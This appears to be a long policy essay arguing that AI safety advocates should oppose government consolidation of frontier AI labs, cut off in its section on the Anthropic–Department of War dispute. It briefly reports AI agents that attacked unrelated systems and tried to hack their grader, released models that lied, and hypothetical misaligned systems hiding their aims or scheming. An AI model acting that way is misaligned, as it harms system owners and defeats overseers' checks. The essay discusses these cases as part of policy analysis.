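# The case for AI safety advocates opposing government consolidation of frontier AI labs

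## What government consolidation would mean, and who proposes it

Under proposals for government consolidation of frontier AI, a state would take control of the development of the most capable AI models, usually by merging several companies' work into one project. These companies, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the debate is about the United States, where the labs or their parent companies are headquartered.

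For several years, government consolidation of AI labs came up mostly in AI safety circles, classified policy discussions and speculative scenarios. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* dates the start of public debate to early 2026, when the US Department of War and Anthropic fell out over military uses of AI. Since then a senator, the president, the head of a lab and several commentators have each backed some form of public ownership. People who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI disagree about whether to welcome public ownership, and some argue that they should oppose it.

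### Consolidation and its neighbours

The most important decisions at a frontier lab are what to train and what to release. In an unregulated industry, the company makes both. It may follow a safety framework, a published policy stating which model abilities trigger which safeguards, and it may let an independent outside evaluator test its models or review its safety claims. Several forms of government involvement are called consolidation, and they differ greatly in how much control over these decisions they move from the company to the government.

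Regulation lets the company decide what to train and release, subject to conditions. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) reports in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, a column hostile to Anthropic, that the company is promoting a draft bill under which regulators would block the release of a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. Below that threshold, Anthropic would still train and release what it liked. In regulated competition, several companies compete under binding safety rules that the government enforces from outside, while in a private race the same companies compete with little binding regulation.

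Procurement makes the government a customer. The Department of War can negotiate terms of use or switch to another supplier, but the lab decides what to train and what to sell to other customers.

A minority stake makes the government a part-owner. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants under the CHIPS Act, a semiconductor subsidy law, into shares at $20.47 each, according to Tom's Hardware. The other shareholders can outvote it, so Intel's board and managers still decide what Intel makes. But a stake can also carry special rights out of proportion to its size. The government holds such a "golden share" in U.S. Steel and used it to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes. A golden share in a frontier lab could include a veto over releases.

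Soft nationalization is a gradual build-up of state control through contracts, security rules, orders and partial stakes, without full ownership. Some of it has already happened. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking labs to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. A month later the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026). The government had this control over release without holding any shares in OpenAI, although the company had chosen what to train.

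Nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a company. If Washington bought every share of OpenAI and left Anthropic and Google alone, officials could appoint OpenAI's board and so decide what it trained and released, but the other two companies would still make their own choices. Under consolidation, one office would decide for all the merged labs. A government could do this without buying the companies, by using contracts or orders to direct their staff and computers into one programme. A state project is a single frontier programme under government direction, whether civilian or military.

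### Four test cases

Arguments about consolidation come out differently depending on which arrangement the speaker has in mind. Four cases cover most of what people have proposed.

- **(a) A passive public shareholding.** The government holds perhaps 5% of each lab through a fund that collects dividends and does not vote. The labs decide what to train and release.
- **(b) A voting public stake with board seats.** A public commission holds a large block of each lab's shares, votes them and names directors. Training and release remain company decisions, but public directors help to make them. The labs stay separate.
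- **(c) A civilian national laboratory.** The labs become public research institutions with money and oversight from Congress. A publicly appointed management decides what to train, and publishes much of what it learns.
- **(d) A classified project under a security agency.** Staff, chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so that whoever copies them has the model) move into one programme. Classification, the legal restriction of information to people with a security clearance and a need to know it, covers the work. Officials decide what to train and release, and outsiders may not learn that a model exists.

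Only the classified project is consolidation by definition. The national laboratory would be consolidation if it brought several labs under one management. The voting stake would give the state influence over several companies without merging them, and the passive shareholding would barely affect who controls them. An argument that succeeds against the classified project may therefore not apply to the passive shareholding, even though newspapers call both nationalization.

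### The proposals, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, could arrive by about 2027 and that far stronger systems would soon follow. He expected the US government to respond by gathering the leading labs' work into a classified national project comparable to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. He thought the government would not leave a technology that could decide wars to start-ups, and that start-ups could not protect it from Chinese espionage. As of December 2026 the leading labs remain separate companies. Merging them would also be more awkward than recruiting physicists was in 1942, because Google DeepMind's work is closely tied to the rest of Google's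 business.

The idea of a small public stake came largely from industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first pitched it to Trump in early 2025, according to reporting relayed in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. Altman presents this as a way to spread the gains, but one investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked more like a bid for favour with the administration.

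Trump publicly took up the idea on 5 June 2026, telling reporters that Americans could become partners in the companies and would like AI better for it. His administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited by Lichtenberg. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* puts a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, and says such a stake would give the government a financial reason to help the labs grow. In Chalfant's *Debatable* (2026), Senator Angus King of Maine asked whether a government would pass a rule that cut the profits of a company it partly owned. So even a passive shareholding, which leaves every decision with the labs, could weaken the rules they must follow.

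The talks about government stakes have produced no announced deal. At the start of July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the government 5%, in the hope that other labs would do the same. Axios' source called the conversations very preliminary, and Axios judged that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, since the Intel stake had relied on the CHIPS Act. Trump had said in June that he had spoken to all the companies, but a few days after the OpenAI report PYMNTS published *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) still described stakes as a prospect on 1 November. The government also had no sovereign wealth fund to hold stakes when the talks began. Trump had ordered a plan for one in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June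 2026 that it did not yet exist.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a left-wing independent, wants the government to have a far larger share, with voting rights. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, which the bill defines to include data centres, chips and advanced robotics as well as models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The company would pay the tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of the total. A lab with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving each existing owner's portion. The rule would apply to every class of share, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. If a company later issued more shares, it would owe further payments to keep the public stake from falling below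 half.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote these shares and name as many directors as the shares allow. The president would appoint the commission's members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than four members could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The directors named by the commission could put public safety or worker welfare ahead of profit without liability.

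Sanders's stated purpose is to let the public slow AI down. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a commission that would block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. The commission would have exactly half of the votes, so it could block any measure that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. This would give it real power over mergers or board appointments, but less over training runs, which managers can often begin without asking shareholders. The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has that effect. This clause keeps the labs separate and makes the bill the clearest example of test case (b). It might also prevent the commission from making every lab pause the same dangerous work at the same time, which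 is what a safety-minded owner would most want to do.

The annual payout, however, would give the fund's commissioners their own reason to want the labs to earn more. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5% a year, about $350 billion or roughly $1,000 per person. Because the fund could not sell its shares, the cash would have to come from company dividends, as Sanders acknowledged to reporters in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, according to Lichtenberg.

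BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill, S. 4825, and no action since it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call described passage as unlikely under a Republican Congress. Unless both chambers pass it first, the bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposed a model close to the civilian national laboratory. (Bruce Schneier is a security technologist, and Sanders is Nathan E. Sanders, not the senator.) If investors abandoned the two companies, the government would step in and split each in two. The research and product side would become a public agency modeled on the national labs, under congressional oversight, and local or regional bodies would run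 the computing side as a regulated utility, like water or electricity. Schneier and Sanders want openness, democratic values in place of corporate profit, and less waste, since cooperating public labs would not need to duplicate each other's expensive training runs. They also want the agencies to give up the pursuit of AGI, which they call fanciful. Many safety advocates would welcome a public lab that stopped pursuing AGI, though few would call the goal fanciful.

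Ackerman (2026) went furthest in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column of 30 October that describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. When readers took him to be proposing a bailout, he answered that the owners should get nothing, and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The legal basis is doubtful, since the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. The Act's powers also belong to the president, so a seizure under it could end in a classified project at least as easily as in a civilian laboratory.

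### Why safety advocates divide, and the thesis

Safety advocates are researchers, employees, campaigners and funders whose main aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some work inside the labs. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, wrote in the autumn of 2026 that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Ackerman cites both in support of seizure, but their views don't necessarily support it, because a person can believe that the labs are gambling with people's lives and still expect a government to take greater risks.

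Whether an advocate supports consolidation depends largely on what they think causes the danger. *the left should start taking ai capabilities seriously*, an essay written for left-wing organisers and also posted for safety readers, says that misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, could result from a political failure to coordinate an arms race or from a more straightforward technical failure. Its author finds some form of nationalization appealing because of the arms race. If companies cut corners mainly because they fear each other, merging them removes that fear. If the main trouble is that nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, a merger solves nothing by itself, and what matters is whether a state project would notice and admit its mistakes. Supporters also tend to picture something like the civilian laboratory, while opponents tend to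 picture something like the classified one.

The case for opposition has two steps:

1. **The comparative claim.** Consolidation would make a catastrophe, or a grave abuse of power, likelier than a realistic alternative would.
2. **The practical claim.** Safety advocates should therefore oppose it.

The comparative claim covers two kinds of harm, and consolidation might reduce one while increasing the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state project cut the chance of a catastrophic accident from 10% to 7% but raised the chance that officials would use AI to escape the law from 3% to 8%. If the two harms were equally bad and could not both occur, the total risk would rise from 13% to 15% and the claim would hold. An advocate who thought extinction much worse than tyranny could accept these numbers and still prefer the state project.

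The word "realistic" matters as much as "likelier" in this claim. If the realistic alternative is a private race, opponents of consolidation have to show that a government would do worse than companies under heavy commercial pressure. If it is regulated competition, the claim is easier to defend, but only if Congress might actually pass binding rules. It is unfair for an opponent to compare the likely version of a state project with ideal regulation, or for a supporter to compare an ideal state project with the likely version of regulation.

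Even if government consolidation would be worse than the alternatives, AI safety advocates should oppose it only if opposition could change the outcome without taking too much away from other work. People who think consolidation is inevitable deny that it could. If they are right, the better response may be to bargain over the terms of a state project.

### The free-market objection

The loudest American opposition to public ownership rests on grounds other than AI safety. In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, Thierer argues that full ownership and small stakes both reflect the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. In his view, competition reveals which ideas work, while officials who own companies must pick winners, and companies that depend on officials learn to please them. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline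 routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to help reform the board, and Kahn concluded that it served the airlines so faithfully that the only remedy was to abolish it. Thierer adds that the United States would lose its lead over foreign rivals under state direction, and that officials with power over AI companies would use it to control speech.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, focuses on liberty. Ma reports that he fears a "central government AI" would rewrite history, conduct mass surveillance of citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks considers this a worse danger for conservatives than a central bank digital currency.

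Sacks and the safety advocates who oppose consolidation have much the same worry about abuse of power, but they disagree about speed. If a state project slowed AI development by several years, Thierer would consider that a drawback, while many safety advocates would consider it the best argument for the project. Thierer also lists review procedures, licensing and compliance mandates among the harms of nationalization, and prefers broad taxes and generally applicable rules. But regulated competition, the alternative to consolidation, would involve some of those same procedures, so a safety advocate who accepted the entire free-market objection would also be arguing against regulated competition.

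## The argument to be answered: private competition erodes safety

Thierer and Sacks see competition between AI companies as a protection, but supporters of consolidation see it as a main source of the danger. These supporters point to four effects of having several companies build frontier AI at once. Companies cut safety work to finish first, and no company can pause without falling behind its rivals. Each extra developer also adds another chance that someone builds a misaligned system, and another set of computers from which a thief could copy model weights. Opponents of a state project have to show either that these effects are smaller than they look or that something short of a merger would reduce them.

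### Cutting safety to finish first

Safety work takes researchers, computing power and time that a lab could otherwise use to make its next model more capable. Suppose two labs could each release a model in June or test it for three more months first. If only one runs the tests, the other reaches the market first and takes customers and investment. Both labs might prefer that both run the tests, yet each has a reason to skip them whatever the other does.

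People inside the labs describe this pressure. Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on model training there and at OpenAI. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes his complaint that both companies were racing straight towards AI that improves itself. A few days after Coxon left, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can worsen the risks of losing control of AI and of criminals using it for cyberattacks or bioterrorism. Their agreement is some evidence that the pressure is real, since Coxon had just quit in protest and Amodei was preparing to take Anthropic public, but it doesn't show how much the pressure reduces safety.

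### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

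Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, as long as the AI is safe. For a team with enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's skill, and call the difference in skill the lead. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − lead. It compares two options:

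- **Stay behind.** The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- **Overtake.** The follower wins with its own lower safety level, so this option is worth almost *s* − lead.

Overtaking is better when *s* − lead is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* being greater than lead ÷ *e*. The leader therefore takes precautions up to that level and stops, because with any more it would tempt the follower to cut its own precautions and win. Since safety can't exceed 1, the result is:

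**Leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, or 1 if that is smaller.**

Armstrong and colleagues also argue that the front-runner can be careful when it has a big lead but must take risks in a close race between hostile teams.

Adding teams increases the danger in this version of the model, because the best two out of many tend to be closely matched. If enmity is 1 and skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. But they also find that adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats a large field.

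The model leaves out some of the reasons a company might want to be careful. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion with Armstrong, a reader suggested that developers need some safety just to make a product that works in the real world. If so, only the later precautions slow a team down. The model also assumes that everyone knows how dangerous each shortcut is. A lab or state project that underestimated the danger would take more risks than the formula predicts.

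### The rival that a merger leaves in place

Merging every American lab would still leave foreign competitors, above all in China. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity toward each other, but Washington probably minds losing to Beijing more than one American lab minds losing to another. A rough way to allow for this is to consider each rival separately and assume that the leader's safety can't exceed the lowest limit that any of them sets.

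Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading American lab is 0.1 ahead of its nearest domestic rival and that their enmity is 0.4. Its safety is then 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. (The rival gets 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 by staying behind and 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 by overtaking, so it gains nothing by cutting safety to overtake.) A foreign rival that is 0.3 behind with enmity 1 would allow a safety of 0.3, so the domestic rival sets the limit. Merging the American labs removes the domestic rival, but safety rises only to the foreign limit of 0.3, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 70%.

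Other inputs give very different results:

| Change to the example | Safety with separate labs | Safety after a merger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Domestic labs nearly level (lead 0.02) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Domestic labs more hostile (enmity 1) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Foreign rival less hostile (enmity 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Merger doubles the foreign lead to 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Merger cuts the foreign lead to 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

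A merger helps most when the domestic labs are closely matched, or when the foreign rival is far behind or fairly friendly. It does harm if it shrinks the domestic lead over that rival below 0.25.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, considers how merging the American labs would affect the race with China. Pooling the labs' computing power might speed up American development, and a longer lead would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more quickly. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project, and Beijing might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the effect could go either way, though their best guess is that the race would intensify.

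Amodei's essay uses similar reasoning about leads. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported in December that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. This limit on slowing down would apply to a state project as much as to Anthropic.

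Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or military drones, and a slightly better score on a test of model ability might make no difference in battle. Bauschard also warns that Beijing could respond to a large American lead by attacking American interests before the lead became permanent. The race model can't represent this danger, because its teams choose only how careful to be and can't sabotage each other. It also excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

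The foreign rival also gives opponents of consolidation a stronger argument than the small gain in the example. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought piece, several readers asked why the project shouldn't be global. One of the piece's authors replied that the case for merging American and Chinese development is probably stronger than the case for merging American labs, because Washington can regulate a race between its own companies but nobody can regulate a race between the two countries in the same way. The authors think the two countries are very unlikely to agree to a merger. But if the point about regulation is right, a national merger addresses the race that a government could already control.

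### Rules and reputation as substitutes

In the example, a legal minimum could raise safety as much as a merger. Suppose the government forbade any American lab to go below a safety level of 0.2. The leader could then go as high as 0.3, the same level that a merger achieves, without letting its domestic rival overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues don't include a regulator, although the same LessWrong reader proposed adding one.

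The rule works only if inspectors can tell 0.2 from 0.1, and real safety isn't given as a number. Davidson and Hadshar think it fairly feasible to regulate racing between Western labs, but they list this among the ways they could be wrong, since good regulation is hard, especially in such a new field. One commenter thought regulation would probably go poorly, and argued that successful regulation would amount to centralization anyway, because one authority would decide who could train which models and how. Davidson replied that "centralization" should mean a single project training all the most advanced models. Rules that control new training runs still leave several organisations with strong AI and none with sole control of it. The distinction matters because Davidson and Hadshar oppose a single project mainly for the power it would hold. It also means that a supporter who cares only about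 accidents might be satisfied with strictly regulated competition.

Davidson and Hadshar also argue that competition can improve safety. Rival companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Amodei calls this a race to the top and says Anthropic has pursued it from the start.

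The same commenter replied that no such race had appeared. Companies had published plenty of safety research, the commenter said, but little of it was directly useful for products, because sharing useful work would help competitors. The commenter later added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the commenter, had switched to them because they were more capable. A deeper problem with relying on customers is that a misaligned system that hides its aims would behave well in everyday use, giving them no bad experience to react to. A third participant thought customers might still avoid such a system if laboratory tests had caught similar ones carrying out harmful plans.

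Davidson accepted much of this. He had become more worried about racing and now thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. He doubted that an ordinary government-led project would be much better at keeping misaligned models off the market, though he thought a well-designed one under responsible people could be far better. His revised view suggests that partial mergers deserve more attention than they get. Going from six labs to two would remove several competitors and still leave a second lab able to check the leader's work.

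### Why no company pauses alone

Amodei's September essay is the clearest statement by a lab's leader that slowing down requires coordination. He gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

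Amodei's plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each lab with access like an employee's, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it made the limits on speed depend on the rest of the industry. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Supporters of consolidation would predict that a company will let inspectors in but won't give up its lead on its own.

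Within nine hours of the essay's publication on 12 September, according to Berkowitz, the leaders of other labs had endorsed it in principle, including Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down at once without waiting for the government, and said that if they refused, the public would know they were trying to shape regulation in their own favour.

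OpenAI partly met the challenge. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI also said it had talked to rivals, including Anthropic and Google, about pausing. So the claim that competition prevents any company from pausing is too strong. A company can pause for a while after a bad scare, or when pausing improves its reputation. It is much harder to stay paused while a competitor catches up, and OpenAI's talks with its rivals suggest that it knew this.

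The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. (Altman said that weekend that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026.) In Karpf's view, every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require the kind of testing it already does. He also thinks Anthropic could revise any part that got in its way.

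Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the fines for breaking rules are severe. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the people at the next desk earned, he expects many would end up applying to work for Anthropic. If the company's investors paid them well, they would hardly be independent. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

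These criticisms weaken the case for self-regulation, but they don't show that the state should own the labs. Karpf wants evaluators backed by government force, and cites former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's argument that the agency could already hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Public inspectors with their own budget and legal powers would meet most of his objections while leaving the labs in private hands.

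A merged project would still have one real advantage over well-regulated companies. As commenters on the Forethought piece noted, fewer people have to agree before a single project stops. If its researchers saw early signs that a model was scheming against them, they could spend months studying it without losing ground to a domestic rival. But Davidson and Hadshar argue that if a government merges the labs to beat China, officials who then propose a pause will be arguing against the project's purpose.

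Some commenters thought a central project would be slower even if nobody ordered a pause, and counted this in its favour. One compared it to fusion energy, where American funding went mostly to a single reactor design for about half a century and progress was slow. Others replied that progress in fusion had depended on better magnets and materials, so its slowness may have had little to do with central control. Davidson answered that bureaucracy slows everything, including safety work, and makes an organisation less competent when competence matters most. The delay would help only if the project used the time well.

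### More developers, more chances of failure

Several labs might be more dangerous than one even if none of them felt pressure to hurry. A commenter on the Forethought piece compared building an advanced AI to drawing from an urn that contains some aligned systems and some misaligned ones, so more projects mean more draws. If each system has an independent 5% risk of catastrophic misalignment, the chance that at least one is catastrophically misaligned rises from 5% with one system to about 23% with five.

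The argument also needs the premise that one bad system does more harm than one good system can prevent. The commenter defended this by claiming that attack is easier than defence, because people die easily and can't be replaced, an AI could extort a few key people, and engineered diseases seem easier to spread than to stop. An aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one might therefore give little protection.

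Davidson replied that one good lab might make the others safe. It could find and share an alignment method that works for very capable systems, show convincingly through experiments that standard training leads to power-seeking AI, or prove that careful development can be profitable. The commenter estimated that these achievements, if they happened, would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubted that a company would give its most valuable safety methods to competitors.

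Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a 40% chance of solving it. With one project, there is a 60% chance that nobody has the solution and that no other lab is in a position to notice. With five, two labs certainly have it, but the other three may still release dangerous systems. The better option depends on how much damage those three could do before the others stopped them. Davidson thought the labs that had solved alignment would win out at the capability levels of the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

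The urn comparison also leaves out two complications. A single project that trained five generations of models would also draw five times, so the number of companies doesn't neatly match the number of draws. The risks are also probably not independent, because labs use similar methods. If those methods produce misaligned systems, all five labs may fail together, in which case extra labs add little danger but also little chance that one of them will succeed.

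In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison of AI development to a dice roll with a fixed probability of disaster. He says the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The commenter had already accepted that better research would improve the mix in the urn. Care makes each draw safer, but fewer draws would still be safer than many. Amodei's point matters more for the choice between a merger and regulation, because halving the risk of each system does about as much good as halving the number of systems.

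### Where the weights are kept

If several labs have about equally capable models, a thief needs to break into only one of them, so the industry is only as secure as its least secure lab. A commenter illustrated this with invented odds. An attack on a single national project might have a 50% chance of success. With three separate labs, attackers would have to divide their efforts and might have only a 33% chance against each, but their chance of stealing at least one model would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. A national project could also draw on the government's best defences.

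Davidson and Hadshar accept that, other things being equal, a single project would be harder to steal from. But they argue that a national project would attract more determined attacks, and attract them sooner, before its defences were ready. It might also have more people who could leak secrets. Three labs with 100 staff each have 300, while a national project set up to beat China might have 1,000. The government could also provide strong security to separate companies, or require it of them. One of them expected that the government could protect between two and five projects against most attacks by foreign states. They argue that security needs to be good enough for the danger, and that several projects might all reach that standard even if one project would be safer still.

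Another commenter objected that the authors were comparing a powerful national project with weaker private labs. The commenter argued that equally capable models are equally worth stealing whoever built them, so a fair comparison would hold ability fixed, and the single project would then be safer from theft because it would be better defended. The authors replied that the merger itself would change China's behaviour. If the United States gathered all its AI talent in one place, China would conclude that AGI mattered more than anything else and that the United States meant to dominate, and it would try harder to steal the weights than if a private lab had built an equally capable model. The commenter found this plausible but pointed out that it assumes a project built to beat China, and that one built to make AI safe might send a different signal.

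Supporters have the stronger argument about terrorists and criminals. Better defences would keep most of them out, and a national project would give them little new reason to attack. China is the most able to get past those defences and the most likely to respond to a merger by trying harder to steal the technology. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a single project to do more to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to keep it from China.

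Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reach a similar result from a much more pessimistic starting point. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the current course. They compare lightly regulated private development with an American national project that races for global dominance. They rate the risk of misuse as high under private development but low under the national project, because the project can impose safeguards centrally and keep its models from spreading. They rate the risk of loss of control as high in both cases, and the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as medium under private development and high under the national project. They would rather build the means for an internationally coordinated halt than follow either course. But their national project is in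 an arms race from the start, so their ratings are less applicable to a civilian laboratory with no orders to win one.

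## Military and security priorities under state control

Barnett and Scher's ratings assume a national project with orders to win an arms race. Opponents of consolidation argue that most state projects would get orders of that kind. Their argument has three premises:

1. A state project would answer to security agencies, such as the Department of War and the intelligence services.
2. Those agencies would rank advantage over rivals above caution.
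3. A state owner would remove the company's power to refuse uses of its models that it considers dangerous or wrong.

The first two premises are about what the people in charge would want, and the third is about who could stop them. If all three are true, a state project would put AI into weapons and surveillance sooner, and with fewer limits, than private labs would. The best evidence on each comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War that began in the autumn of 2025 and was still in the courts a year later.

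### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who drafted much of Trump's AI action plan, told the podcast EconTalk (2026) that the Biden administration accepted a contract for classified work that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that find, track and kill a target without human involvement. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration expanded the contract to as much as $200 million and kept both limits.

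The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei wrote to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance laws were not written with AI in mind.

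Ball gave an example of the gap in the law on EconTalk. Many weather apps sell their users' location data, and the government can buy it without a warrant because the law does not count the purchase as surveillance. Until recently, agencies had too few analysts to study many people this way. AI could do the work of tens of millions of analysts, so this lawful practice could become mass surveillance in the ordinary sense.

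On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

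Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Department of War. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also faulted the company for an executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had since told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

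Lin found it hard to believe that the department feared sabotage. The day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close". The threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that its maker might sabotage it.

### What each legal power permits

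The department can stop buying from a company without any special power. Lin accepted that it could choose any vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth went further by using two procurement laws that also restrict what contractors may use in their work for the department.

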